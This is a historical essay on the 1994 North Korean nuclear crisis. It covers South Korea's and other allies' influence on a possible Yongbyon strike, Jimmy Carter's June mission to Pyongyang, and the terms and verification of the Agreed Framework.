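Perry flew to Seoul in April 1994 to get to know Defense Minister Rhee. Rhee told him that another war would leave South Korea "totally wiped out" and destroy everything it had built since the 1950s. But he agreed with Perry that the allies should strengthen their defenses even if Pyongyang called that provocative, according to the National Security Archive's summary of the cable about their meeting. The summary mentions no discussion of bombing Yongbyon, though censors removed much of the cable before releasing it.

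A strike on Yongbyon might have harmed South Korea even if the North had not retaliated. James Laney, the American ambassador in Seoul, recalled in an interview for ADST, *Ambassador James T. Laney* (2011), that he and General Luck had expected the prevailing wind to carry radioactive dust from Yongbyon into South Korea. Ashton Carter's planners believed they could avoid this danger.

South Korea's influence is easiest to see in a dispute over Patriot missiles, which can shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. Luck had asked for them, but in January 1994 Foreign Minister Han Sung-joo spent an hour in Washington urging Vice President Al Gore to postpone the deployment because talks with the North were at a delicate stage. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Confrontation with North Korea* (2003), the transcript of a reunion of American and South Korean officials, includes an account by Daniel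 Poneman, Clinton's adviser on nonproliferation. He said Clinton's advisers were reluctant to overrule a field commander so soon after American losses in Somalia, but agreed to wait after Luck sent word that cooperation with Seoul mattered more than getting the missiles at once.

In March a North Korean negotiator threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire". Shoppers bought up the city's instant noodles, and President Kim Young-sam soon accepted the Patriot missiles in a call with Clinton. South Korea had delayed the missiles only briefly. But the Americans had held back a defensive weapon to keep South Korea's cooperation, so they were unlikely to bomb North Korea if South Korea objected.

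South Korea also limited what the United States could negotiate. Its government wanted the North to deal with Seoul before Washington resumed its own talks, so the failed compromise of March 1994 included an exchange of envoys between the two Koreas. Gallucci told the reunion he doubted talks would have resumed that spring if Han had not been willing to drop this condition. Poneman complained that the Americans had ended up "negotiating with ourselves and with our allies" instead of with North Korea.

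Kim wanted to prevent a war, but he distrusted the deal that was supposed to prevent it, even when it was near. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Memcon w/ Pres Kim of South Korea 14 Jul* (1994), a declassified set of the two presidents' conversations, includes a tense 48-minute call from October 1994. Kim told Clinton that conservatives and pro-Americans had turned against him over the coming agreement, and that he would not trust North Korea even if it signed.

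### The telephone call Kim Young-sam remembered

Kim later claimed to have stopped an American attack. In an interview summarized in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May, 2000* (2000), he said he had heard in June 1994 that Laney was about to announce the departure of embassy families, which he took as a sign of war. He summoned Laney and told him that he would not move "even a single soldier" of South Korea's 650,000 troops if bombing Yongbyon led to war. He then argued with Clinton by telephone for 32 minutes until Clinton gave way. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) quotes Kim's memoir, in which he said that allowing a war would have been a sin "before history and the Korean people".

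The details changed as Kim retold the story. At a press conference covered in Fox News' *Clinton and Former South Korean President Argued Over Attacking North*, he said that Clinton had told him of an "immediate bombardment" and was sending one aircraft carrier and seven cruisers and destroyers. In a later radio interview, reported by Na (2009) in *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994*, he said there were two carriers and 33 destroyers. That would have been most of the destroyers in the US Navy, though Kim may have meant warships of all kinds. Some commentators accept his account, as *Thank Kim Young-sam for preserving the peace* (2015) does in The Japan Times.

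Laney told ADST that the conversation with him "didn't happen at all" and that White House logs showed no such call to Clinton. Poneman, who said he took notes on all the presidential calls, remembered no decision to attack in any of them. Han, Kim's own foreign minister, complained at the reunion of "half-truths and myths" and of former politicians who wanted credit for stopping a strike. A 2021 fact-check in the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, *S. Korean presidential contender claims N. Korea wouldn't have nukes*, reports that Gallucci and other American officials denied that the two presidents had spoken at the time.

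That last denial is too broad if it covers early June. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994), Clinton called Kim, who was visiting Moscow, on 3 June to discuss North Korea. But this call does not fit Kim's story well. Kim said that he summoned Laney in Seoul before the call and that Jimmy Carter arrived about three days after it, which would put the call around 10 June.

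The Clinton Presidential Library set contains only one call from June 1994, a fifteen-minute conversation on 22 June about North Korea's offer of a freeze. Neither president mentioned a strike. The set leaves out at least two known calls, one on 3 June and one about Patriot missiles, so the absence of the call Kim described does not prove that he invented it.

A better reason to doubt Kim is that Perry never formally proposed the strike, so there was no decision for Kim to reverse and no strike was imminent when he says he objected. Poneman said the administration did not consult South Korea on the plan because doing so would only have "generated hysteria".

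Kim may still have believed that bombing was close. His chief of staff, Park Kwan-yong, later said he felt numb when he learned that the Americans had planned, without telling Seoul, an operation that could start a war. Han insisted that Washington had kept him well informed, but his examples were about reinforcements. Kim's national security adviser, Chung Chung-wook, admitted that the two presidents' offices had not consulted closely on military planning. If Kim heard rumors of a secret plan while Americans were preparing to leave, he had some reason for alarm.

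Park and Kidron cite a 2008 US embassy cable, published by WikiLeaks, in which Kim told an American diplomat that he regretted persuading Clinton to call off the airstrikes. By then North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. Yet in the 2009 radio interview he still said that the United States would have attacked if he had not objected. His regret shows how he judged the outcome in hindsight, but it is not independent evidence that the call took place, because it rests on the same memory.

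### Why evacuating Americans was dangerous

Laney estimated that 70,000 to 80,000 American civilians lived in South Korea, and he was also responsible for evacuating British, Canadian and Australian citizens. A war could trap them within range of North Korean guns, but evacuating them might convince North Korea that the United States was about to attack and lead it to strike first. Laney recalled that the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and his generals feared a buildup like the one before the Gulf War. When embassy staff asked in May about an evacuation, Laney refused because he did not want to signal an attack.

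An evacuation would also have alarmed South Koreans and their trading partners. Chung said Kim reacted strongly to an American decision to evacuate civilians because he expected immediate damage to the economy. Laney maintained that he never told Kim of such a decision. Based on Chung's recollection, Kim probably did object to an evacuation, even if the argument about bombing never happened.

Private departures could also cause alarm. Parents at Seoul's international school took their children home early for the summer. Lee (2026) writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Program Summoned by the Iran War* that Laney hurried his grandchildren back to the United States and that Japan was reportedly preparing to evacuate its citizens.

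Laney did not think a wartime evacuation would work anyway. The plan was for civilians to gather at the American military base in Seoul and leave by bus. He expected parents to be searching for their children and desperate South Koreans to storm the gates while North Korea shelled the city.

Around 16 June, Luck told Laney that Washington was ready to send the first of more than 20,000 extra troops. Both men knew of plans for a buildup, but Laney said neither had asked for these troops or knew they were about to leave. They sent Washington a joint cable objecting that the deployment might provoke North Korea before anyone had arranged to evacuate civilians. Gallucci later told Laney that officials had never seen such a cable from an ambassador and a commanding general together, and that they "backed off". But Jimmy Carter reported progress from Pyongyang at almost the same time, so the cable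 may have mattered less than Laney believed.

### Japan's bases and money

About 45,000 American troops were in Japan, and reinforcements for Korea would have passed through its ports and airfields. Under a 1960 agreement, the United States had to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from Japanese bases. A secret understanding made an exception for an emergency response to an attack on United Nations forces in Korea, but it did not clearly cover an American first strike. Ships at sea could still have attacked Yongbyon, so Japan had much less power to prevent a raid than to obstruct the long war that might have followed.

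American commanders asked Japan for more than a thousand kinds of support, including fuel, hospital care and minesweeping. Japanese officials found they lacked legal authority to provide much of it, because the constitution renounces war and no law yet set out how Japan could support American forces in a nearby conflict.

Japan also lacked a stable government to change the law. Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa, who had told Kim in 1993 that Japan wished to avoid drastic measures, including sanctions, resigned in April 1994. His successor lasted two months. The next prime minister, Tomiichi Murayama, was a Socialist whose party had long been friendly with Pyongyang, though Clinton told Kim in July that Murayama had promised to keep Japan's existing policy.

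Japan mattered to sanctions because Koreans living there sent money to North Korea, much of it through Chongryon, an association loyal to Pyongyang. Estimates in 1994 ran from about $600 million to well over $1 billion a year, which would have rivaled North Korea's export earnings. Later research suggested the true figure was below $100 million. If so, banning the transfers would have hurt North Korea much less than the ban's supporters hoped.

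A Japanese ban on sending money to North Korea would have been hard to enforce. Travelers carried cash there by ferry, and senders could route money through other countries. Japanese officials also worried about unrest among Korean residents. Without a United Nations resolution, the government had little legal power to stop the payments, so a Chinese veto would have made it harder for Japan to act.

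### China's veto

China had abstained in May 1993, when the Security Council merely urged North Korea to comply with inspections. Sanctions would have required much more of Beijing. China supplied roughly three-quarters of North Korea's imported fuel and two-thirds of its imported food, so sanctions could hardly work unless China enforced them. China did not want a nuclear-armed North Korea, but the regime's collapse could have sent refugees into China and brought American troops to its border. Chung thought Chinese officials also feared that too much pressure would make North Korea more reckless.

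China could not veto an American air strike, but its 1961 defense treaty with North Korea applied if another state attacked the North. An American first strike would therefore have given Pyongyang a stronger claim to Chinese help than a war it had started itself. China had little wish to repeat its 1950 intervention against American forces in Korea, but American planners could not assume it would stay out if their troops approached its border again.

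In June 1994, however, China helped put pressure on North Korea. Han told the Nautilus Institute reunion that China had warned North Korea not to count on a Chinese veto of sanctions. Russia had already said it would not honor its defense treaty with the North. Han considered China's warning and the American show of force the two main reasons North Korea invited Jimmy Carter. The Security Council never voted on sanctions, so it is unclear whether China would have vetoed them, or abstained and then kept trading with the North.

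### Did South Korea's refusal give North Korea the bomb?

Park and Kidron argue that South Korea's refusal to accept the consequences of war best explains North Korea's success. In their account, Israel accepted those consequences and stopped nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but three South Korean presidents, from Kim Young-sam to Roh Moo-hyun, never treated force as an option while North Korea still lacked nuclear weapons.

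Park and Kidron are right that South Korea's leaders strongly opposed a war, but their comparison with Israel makes the two countries' risks look more alike than they were. Greater Seoul lay close to North Korea's huge army. Israel shared no border with Iraq, which was already fighting Iran when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. South Korea might have behaved more like Israel if it had faced a similar risk. If so, its vulnerability explains at least part of what Park and Kidron attribute to its unwillingness to fight.

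Israel also carried out its own strikes, whereas South Korea would have been approving an American one. In June 1994 an American general still had operational control of most South Korean forces, even in peacetime. South Korean President Kim Young-sam could not have stopped missiles launched from American ships. His threat to withhold his army was not very credible, because South Korean soldiers would have had to fight once North Korea attacked their country. South Korea could therefore prevent a strike only if the US government chose to respect its wishes.

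Attacking North Korea over Seoul's objections could have wrecked the American alliance with South Korea, and Japan would have had to wonder whether the United States would treat it the same way. Thomas Hubbard, a senior American diplomat in the 1994 talks, said in 2003 that he was convinced the United States would not have attacked without fully consulting South Korea.

Perry dropped the strike before South Korea could refuse it. Clinton's memoir, as summarized by Hankyoreh, emphasizes the "staggering losses" he had been told to expect. Many of the dead would have been American, so the administration had its own reasons for restraint. South Korea's vulnerability therefore seems to explain the decision better than any refusal does. That vulnerability mattered as much as it did because American officials weighed South Korean deaths when choosing their own policy.

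## Jimmy Carter's mission to Pyongyang in June 1994

Jimmy Carter, who had left office thirteen years earlier, crossed into North Korea on 15 June 1994 to see Kim Il Sung, the country's leader since its founding in 1948. The Clinton administration was then seeking United Nations sanctions against North Korea and deciding how many more troops to send to South Korea. A week later, the administration suspended the sanctions effort and agreed to new talks, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production during the talks.

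### Sanctions, reinforcements and an unwanted war

The sanctions effort began in earnest after the United States broke off talks on 3 June. On 10 June the IAEA suspended its technical aid to North Korea. Three days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency, though not the NPT, and would no longer allow even limited inspections. According to Sigal, its foreign ministry added that it would regard UN sanctions "immediately as a declaration of war".

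Clinton's senior advisers met on 14 June to settle the American draft. They wanted sanctions that would tighten in stages, so they could still threaten harsher ones if North Korea obstructed the inspectors further or left the NPT. Their press guidance, in a file of declassified papers from the Department of Defense (1994), advised officials to say there was "nothing new" in North Korea's talk of war. It included a private note that China had not told the United States it would veto a resolution.

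The first stage of the proposed sanctions was mild. *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* (Fisher 1994), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists an arms embargo, a cut in UN economic aid and an end to scientific cooperation that could help the nuclear program. None of these measures would have restricted the Chinese food and fuel that North Korea depended on. They would also have started slowly. The New York Times expected the Security Council to take weeks to vote, after which North Korea would have another 30 days to comply. That report is attached to *President Clinton's Korea Policy* (D'Amato 1994), a Senate speech by a Republican critic of the administration.

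The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's options for the reinforcements Perry wanted ranged from support staff to squadrons of fighters and bombers and a second aircraft carrier. In *The Carter Visit to Pyongyang* (2008), Kenneth Quinones, a State Department official who worked on the nuclear talks, recalled a figure of 50,000 troops. Ambassador Laney heard of about 20,000 in Seoul, but the two men may have had different options in mind.

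It is also unclear whether Clinton chose an option at the White House meeting on 16 June. Sigal writes that he decided that day to send substantial reinforcements. Perry told Frontline in *William Perry* (2003) that he was still explaining the choices when Carter called from Pyongyang. Clinton had probably not given the order, since Perry was in the room and the Post still described the reinforcements as options two days later.

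Sending troops could have turned a dispute over inspections into a war that neither side wanted. As the Security Council moved toward sanctions, the United States would reinforce South Korea, North Korea might mobilize in response, and the allies would then send more troops and evacuate their civilians. Each government could take these steps in self-defense and still come to believe it had to strike first.

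American officials understood the danger of an unintended war. Quinones recalled that some of his colleagues thought of *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe's armies went to war in 1914. Admiral Charles Larson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that week that the United States might propel itself into "a war we're trying to prevent". According to the National Security Archive, Perry later told North Korean officials that miscalculation had been his greatest fear. But on 17 June he told senators that a move toward sanctions would raise tensions, so American forces would need to be readier.

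Escalation to war would probably have taken weeks. The Security Council vote, the 30-day delay and the buildup would all have given the two governments time to stop, so accounts that put war only hours or days away on 16 June seem exaggerated. But the governments had no good way to tell each other that they wanted to stop. American diplomats could send messages to North Korea's negotiators but had no direct line to Kim Il Sung, the only person who could change North Korean policy.

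### How Carter got permission to go

The fullest account of the trip is Carter's own six-page report, which is among the declassified papers of the Clinton Library (1994). At the start of June, Carter telephoned Clinton, who was about to leave for the D-Day ceremonies in Normandy, and said he was worried about Korea. On 5 June, Gallucci briefed Carter for three hours at Carter's home in Georgia. The briefing convinced Carter that sanctions could lead to war.

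Kim Il Sung had first invited Carter three years earlier, but the State Department had twice talked him out of going. On 6 June North Korea renewed the invitation. Carter meant to tell Clinton that he had decided to accept. In an interview quoted in BBC's *When Carter met Kim*, he recalled that Vice President Gore persuaded him to write that he was "strongly inclined to go" instead, and then got Clinton's approval. Carter's 1994 report supports this account, since it mentions telling Gore of his "strong inclination to accept".

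Fisher reports that Clinton had already chosen Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar as envoys, but North Korea refused to see them. Carter was a riskier messenger because he openly opposed sanctions. Fisher also cites newspaper reports that Clinton telephoned Kim Young-sam on 10 June and assured him that he would not change his mind about sanctions, whatever Carter brought back. If those reports are right, the two presidents spoke around the time Kim claimed to have talked Clinton out of an air strike, though the reports don't mention a strike.

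Clinton's staff tried to keep the trip from looking like a negotiation. According to Quinones, Clinton insisted that Carter only gather facts. The National Security Council dropped Quinones from the party because North Korea might take his presence as a sign that the United States was ready to bargain. A Korean-speaking diplomat who had not worked on the nuclear talks went instead. Carter read his talking points to Gallucci, who suggested no changes. But in a letter to Clinton on 21 June, Carter acknowledged that he had gone with "no instructions, authority, or insight into strategy or diplomacy".

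### Three days in Pyongyang

Carter crossed the demilitarized zone on 15 June with his wife, Rosalynn, and Marion Creekmore, a former ambassador who worked for him. His first meeting, with Foreign Minister Kim Yong Nam, went badly. American and North Korean negotiators had held two rounds of high-level talks in 1993, and the minister insisted on a third before North Korea would do anything. Carter left the meeting thinking that North Korea would probably go to war rather than give in to sanctions.

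Carter woke at three the next morning to decide what to do. He concluded "in desperation" that he should ask Clinton for authority to offer a third round himself. Since he had no secure telephone in Pyongyang, he sent Creekmore back to Panmunjom, the crossing point on the border, with a message to transmit from the South Korean side. Creekmore was to wait there until Carter had met Kim Il Sung later that morning.

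Kim, who was 82, listened to Carter's prepared proposals and accepted them after consulting his advisers. He agreed to freeze the nuclear program during a third round of talks and to consider a permanent freeze if North Korea could replace its graphite reactors with light-water ones. He asked the United States to support that replacement, though he understood that it could not provide the money or equipment directly. He also wanted a guarantee that the United States would not attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. Carter no longer needed the message, so he had Creekmore called back without sending it.

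Kim also agreed to let the international inspectors stay. Carter's interpreter thought Kim had not been properly told about plans to expel them. That afternoon Kang Sok Ju, North Korea's chief nuclear negotiator, told Carter that the government had already decided to expel the inspectors in response to American talk of sanctions. Whenever Kang seemed to retreat from what Kim had promised, Carter asked whether Kang's policy differed from the "Great Leader's", and Kang backed down.

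In the 2003 Frontline interview, Perry said that North Korea had "sent the inspectors out" by June 1994, and called this the clearest sign that it meant to build bombs. Pentagon documents from 1994 contradict him. On 6 June two replacement inspectors were due to arrive in Pyongyang, and on 27 June an inspector serviced the cameras inside the reprocessing plant. Perry told senators on 17 June that North Korea was offering to leave the inspectors in place. North Korea did expel inspectors in December 2002, two months before the interview, so he may have confused the two crises. His mistake makes North Korea seem closer to building bombs in June 1994 than it was.

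After supper on 16 June, when it was still morning in Washington, Carter phoned Gallucci at the White House. He described Kim's offer and said that he was about to discuss it on CNN. By Carter's account, Gallucci did not object. In Quinones's account, Clinton refused Carter's call, Carter arranged the interview to get the White House's attention, and Clinton's staff used CNN to reach him. Carter's version is probably closer to the truth, because he wrote it within days for Clinton, whose own staff had been on the call and could have contradicted him.

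Carter's interview put Clinton under pressure. He could reject an offer the public had already heard about, or explore it and risk seeming to let Carter make his policy. Secretary of State Warren Christopher woke foreign ministers in Asia to agree on a reply. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, spoke to Carter several times during the night in Korea. At about 5:30 a.m. there, Carter understood Lake to say that Washington would accept the terms.

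The misunderstanding became public a few hours later. On a boat trip with Kim on Friday, Carter said in front of a television crew that the United States had "stopped the sanctions activity in the United Nations". Clinton and his aides denied it the same day. They said Lake had read Carter a statement confirming that the sanctions effort would continue.

Carter told reporters that he did not recall hearing this from Lake and had been giving a personal view. In his report to Clinton, he wrote that he had told Kim only what would happen if North Korea kept its promises, and had explained the word "abeyance" to the interpreter. He may well have said that too, but the sentence on television did not include that condition.

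During the boat trip, Kim Il Sung agreed to let joint teams look for the remains of Americans killed in the Korean War, after his wife spoke in favor of it. He also proposed meeting the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, without preconditions, and suggested that each Korea cut its army to 100,000 men. Kim Young-sam accepted the meeting when Carter reached Seoul on 18 June, but Kim Il Sung died on 8 July, before it could take place.

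### How Washington tightened the offer

On 18 June, Lake sent Clinton a memorandum on which parts of Kim's offer were new. North Korea had long sought diplomatic recognition and light-water reactors in return for obeying the NPT. The offer to freeze the program and keep the inspectors "may, however, be a new development", Lake wrote, because it reversed what North Korea had said the week before. An earlier draft, also in the Clinton Library papers, warned that North Korea might not accept the administration's "best-light interpretation" of Kim's words. The final version said only that the offer needed confirmation.

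Lake interpreted Kim's general promise to mean that, while talks continued, North Korea must not put new fuel in the small reactor, must not reprocess the old fuel, and must let the inspectors and their equipment do their work. His staff also revised Clinton's talking points to require that North Korea freeze its program "verifiably".

The condition on refueling was an addition to the terms Carter had discussed with Kim. Carter told reporters on 19 June that his failure to raise it was an "oversight". Without it, North Korea could have restarted the reactor and kept making plutonium while its diplomats talked. The reactor's likely output was about 6.6 kilograms a year, so it would have made about two kilograms during four months of talks, less than half of what one bomb needed.

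| Issue | Kim's offer to Carter, 16 June | American terms, 18 June | North Korea's letter, 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Stay | Stay and work as needed | Accepted |
| Reprocessing the spent fuel | Frozen during talks | None during talks | Accepted |
| Refueling the small reactor | Carter did not ask | None during talks | Accepted |
| Building the larger reactors | Not specified | Not among the three conditions | Not specified |
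| Past plutonium production | Left to the talks | Left to the talks | Left to the talks |

The three conditions left a large gap because they did not stop work on the two unfinished reactors. A cable published by the National Security Archive shows that Gallucci and the North Koreans were still arguing in September about when construction should stop. The gap was tolerable for a few months because neither reactor was close to running.

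The administration also made a concession, dropping its demand that North Korea preserve the evidence of its past plutonium production. It had broken off the talks over that demand. Zalmay Khalilzad, a former Pentagon planner under President Bush, said that such reversals damaged American credibility. The White House replied that its policy had not changed and that the talks would cover access to the suspected waste sites. North Korea's representative at the UN said inspectors would never see them.

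Both sides had some justification for moving on, since the fuel was already out of the reactor and refusing to talk would not have put it back. But Clinton (1994), in *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea*, was less than candid when he answered "No" when asked whether the United States had made any concessions, because dropping the condition was a concession, even if he had good reasons for it.

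The administration was still unsure what Kim's offer meant when Carter came to the White House on Sunday, 19 June. Clinton spoke to him by phone from Camp David. Carter then told reporters that "the crisis is over", a claim Gallucci would not endorse. On Monday the administration consulted outside experts, including Arnold Kanter, who had just publicly called for an ultimatum, but the experts disagreed about what to do.

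One official gave the Washington Post rough odds that reflected opinion inside the White House: a 35 percent chance that North Korea was purely stalling, a 50 percent chance of a real opening that the United States could use, and a 15 percent chance of a much luckier outcome, in which North Korea was making concessions to Carter that it could never have made to the U.S. government.

Gallucci wrote to Kang that day to ask for confirmation. Kang replied on 22 June that North Korea would neither refuel the reactor nor reprocess the fuel "for the sake of the third round", and that the inspectors could stay. He added that sanctions and dialogue were "absolutely" incompatible. He also asked to start the talks on 8 July, two days later than Gallucci had proposed, because of flight connections. Clinton announced the agreement that afternoon and suspended the sanctions effort.

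### Did threats or talks produce the freeze?

Perry credits coercive diplomacy, meaning negotiation backed by a threat of sanctions or force. The timing supports him. North Korea had defied the IAEA for more than a year, then offered a freeze within days of seeing a sanctions draft, while American officials were openly discussing reinforcements. It had also just lost its assurance that China would veto sanctions. Clinton gave a similar explanation on 22 June, though he gave as much credit to having "kept the door open" as to firmness.

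Sigal reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that the United States had tried to coerce North Korea since late 1991 and failed, then tried cooperation and succeeded within four months. Kim's request for light-water reactors went back to North Korea's offers of 1992, and the two governments had discussed such reactors again in July 1993. On this view, Carter's visit changed what Washington was willing to discuss, while the threats of June 1994 left North Korea's aims unchanged. Robert Carlin, a former American intelligence official, made much the same point to the BBC, saying that Carter was "pushing on an open door in North Korea".

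Lake's memorandum supports much of this, since he too thought most of Kim's offer was old. Kang's account of the inspectors also counts against Perry's view. If North Korea decided to expel them because of the sanctions campaign, part of Kim's concession merely canceled a step that the campaign had provoked.

But Sigal draws too sharp a contrast between coercion and cooperation. Before June 1994 the United States had threatened sanctions but had never put a full package before the Security Council, so three years of failure show mainly that weak threats did not work. The administration did not try talks without pressure either. Agendas in the Department of Defense file show that Clinton's advisers were planning for both a third round of talks and sanctions at the same meetings in May. North Korea had also kept its reactor running through most of the period when Sigal thinks it was ready for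 a deal.

Carter thought sanctions mattered to North Korea only as an insult. He reported that its leaders seemed "totally uninterested in the specifics" but could not accept a resolution that branded Kim a liar and a criminal. He was probably right about the first stage of sanctions, which would have done North Korea little harm. His view is harder to defend if he meant sanctions in general. A Pentagon report from late June described food shortages outside Pyongyang and said that Chinese grain was the main source of daily rations.

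Carter's later evidence that North Korea had been ready to fight was stronger than what he reported in 1994. Years afterward, he recalled asking Kim's advisers directly whether they had been planning for war and hearing that they had. His 1994 report contains only Kang's less specific remark that the people and the army were "gearing up now to respond to those sanctions". Kang had good reason to make sanctions sound dangerous to a visitor who already opposed them.

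Critics at the time thought Carter had thrown away American leverage. Lawrence Eagleburger, the former secretary of state, wished Carter had "stayed home". An unnamed former diplomat told the Washington Post that Kim had used Carter to split the coalition against North Korea. Fisher argued that Clinton had shown he would not carry out a threat, and that Japan and South Korea would be harder to persuade next time. Sigal, who admired the mission, agrees that support for sanctions at the Security Council disappeared after Carter spoke against them.

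But the leverage was probably smaller than the critics believed. Even if the Council had voted in early July, the first, mild measures would not have begun until August, about when Fisher expected the fuel to be cool enough to reprocess. Harsher measures would have come later and required China's help. North Korea also accepted the ban on refueling after Carter had weakened the sanctions campaign, which suggests that pressure alone was not producing its concessions. But the ban deprived it of only about half a kilogram of plutonium a month, so its acceptance does not show that it would have made a larger concession without pressure.

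Fisher's advice was similar to what the administration later did. He wanted more troops in Korea and a firm deadline for dismantling the program. But he also proposed offering North Korea diplomatic relations, trade and light-water reactors, with Japan and South Korea paying for the reactors.

Quinones combines the two explanations more persuasively. He thinks that American pressure gave Kim a reason to retreat and that Carter's visit let him do so without appearing to surrender, because a former American president had come to him. Pressure also helped bring about the talks through its effect on Carter, who opposed it. He had held the invitation for three years and finally insisted on going because he thought the sanctions campaign was leading to war.

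Fisher's best objection was that the freeze merely made "a virtue of a necessity". North Korea had promised not to reprocess fuel that was still too radioactive to handle easily, so the promise would barely constrain it until late August. If Kim had only been buying time, reprocessing should have started soon after that, but the fuel was still in the pond when the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

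## The Agreed Framework: terms, verification and eight years of operation

Gallucci and Kang opened the third round of talks in Geneva on 8 July 1994, the day Kim Il Sung died. They suspended the talks after his death, issued a first joint statement on 12 August, and signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. The four-page text, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), set out a program that would take most of a decade.

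### What each side promised

North Korea promised to freeze five facilities within a month: the small reactor, the two unfinished ones, the plant that made their fuel and the reprocessing plant. It would let the IAEA monitor the freeze and eventually dismantle all five facilities itself. It would store its roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods safely and never reprocess them on its own soil. It also agreed to stay in the NPT, carry out its 1991 denuclearization declaration with South Korea and resume talks with the South.

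The United States promised to organize an international consortium that would supply two light-water reactors, with a combined generating capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a "target date" of 2003. Until the first reactor was finished, it would arrange heavy fuel oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year. It would also give formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. Within three months both governments would reduce barriers to trade and investment. Later they would open liaison offices, the lowest level of diplomatic representation, and then exchange ambassadors "as progress is made on issues of concern to each side".

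The oil was meant to replace the energy North Korea gave up by freezing its reactors. A ton of heavy fuel oil holds about 40 gigajoules, and a power station turns about a third of that into electricity, so 500,000 tons a year would supply about 210 megawatts. The three reactors would have produced 255 megawatts at full power, or about 200 if they ran 80 percent of the time. But only the 5-megawatt reactor was working, and replacing its output would have taken about 10,000 tons a year, so almost all the oil replaced electricity that North Korea had never generated.

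The new reactors would make plutonium too, probably more than 400 kilograms a year between them. But their fuel normally stays in for years, too long to produce weapons-grade plutonium, and the State Department said the resulting material was also more dangerous to handle. To get better plutonium, an operator would have to shut the reactor down and open it early, which inspectors would notice. North Korea would also need enriched fuel from abroad, and by then it would have given up its reprocessing plant.

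Gallucci told senators in July 1998 that American negotiators had asked North Korea to accept conventional power stations instead of nuclear reactors. Conventional stations would have been quicker to build and better suited to the country's electrical grid, but North Korea insisted on modern nuclear technology (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998).

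### The order of the steps

Neither government trusted the other, so they divided the exchange into stages. North Korea would not have to account for its past plutonium until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. A later contract defined this as the point when the first reactor's main buildings were finished but still lacked their major equipment. The key nuclear components would arrive only after North Korea had satisfied the IAEA. Shipments of spent fuel out of the country would begin when those components started to arrive and end when the first reactor was complete. North Korea had to finish dismantling its old facilities by the time the whole project was complete.

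| Stage | If North Korea quit | If the United States quit |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze begins and oil arrives | North Korea keeps its plants and fuel rods, plus some oil | North Korea can restart with everything it had |
| Reactor buildings go up | North Korea has unusable buildings and more oil; its rivals have gained years of frozen production | North Korea can still restart |
| IAEA accounts for past plutonium | North Korea gets no nuclear components | North Korea has revealed its past but keeps the rods and plants |
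| Components arrive and spent fuel leaves | North Korea keeps any remaining rods and an unfinished reactor | North Korea has lost some or all of its rods |
| Old plants come down | North Korea keeps whatever still stands, and any new reactor needs foreign fuel | North Korea has lost its plutonium plants |

American officials argued that the United States risked little in the early years, according to *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). If North Korea quit early, they said, it would gain only some oil and help with storing its fuel. If it refused to account for its past nuclear work, it would have the "empty shells" of two reactors.

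North Korea also risked little at first, because it kept everything it needed to resume making plutonium. It told the IAEA that it had to run some of the reprocessing equipment regularly so that the plant would work if the agreement collapsed. The inspectors allowed this for a short time each month. North Korea's biggest concessions came late, and the United States could obtain them only by keeping the reactor project going.

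American officials said they would have preferred an immediate accounting but that North Korea refused. North Korea valued delaying the accounting because the delay gave Washington a reason to keep its promises. *Lessons From The Agreed Framework* (Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, 2004), an excerpt from a book by three of the American officials involved, says that South Korea resisted the delay. American officials overrode its objections because they considered future plutonium production the greater danger, as Gallucci had argued since the autumn of 1993.

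### What inspectors could see

IAEA inspectors visited the frozen facilities from 23 to 28 November 1994. They confirmed that the three operating plants had shut down and that work on the two unfinished reactors had stopped. The agency then kept inspectors in North Korea continuously. They sealed equipment, ran video cameras and made surprise visits with 20 minutes to an hour of warning. A few times a year they photographed the unfinished reactors and compared the pictures with earlier ones.

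American technicians living at Yongbyon began sealing the spent fuel rods in canisters in April 1996 and had finished about 95 percent by the end of January 1998. The inspectors checked that the rods were real spent fuel, but North Korea would not let them measure the plutonium inside. They could therefore be confident that North Korea was not reprocessing the rods, but they did not know exactly how much plutonium the rods contained.

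The inspectors were less sure about other parts of the freeze. North Korea would not let them install instruments on the tanks of liquid waste at the reprocessing plant, so they could not tell whether anyone was removing or altering the waste. North Korea also said it had made only half the graphite blocks for the larger Yongbyon reactor and none for the one at Taechon. This was surprising, because Perry had told Congress in January 1995 that North Korea was expected to finish the Yongbyon reactor that year. North Korea explained that it had stopped making parts in July 1993, when it began discussing light-water reactors with the United States. The IAEA could not rule out a hidden stock of blocks, though spare graphite would have been of little use without another large, conspicuous reactor.

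The waste tanks mattered more because they held evidence about North Korea's past production. Some of the evidence in the fuel rods was also disappearing as the short-lived isotopes that could reveal a rod's history decayed. The IAEA warned repeatedly from 1995 that the chance to check North Korea's original declaration "might be lost". North Korea replied that it did not have to settle the matter until the reactor project was much further along. Its reading of the timetable was the better one, but the agreement also required it to cooperate fully with the monitoring. American officials thought this included preserving evidence, although the text did not say so.

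The IAEA and North Korea also disagreed about what gave the inspectors the right to be there. The IAEA considered its 1992 safeguards agreement still in force. North Korea said the inspectors could enter the frozen facilities only because the Agreed Framework allowed it. On that view, North Korea could expel them if the Agreed Framework ended.

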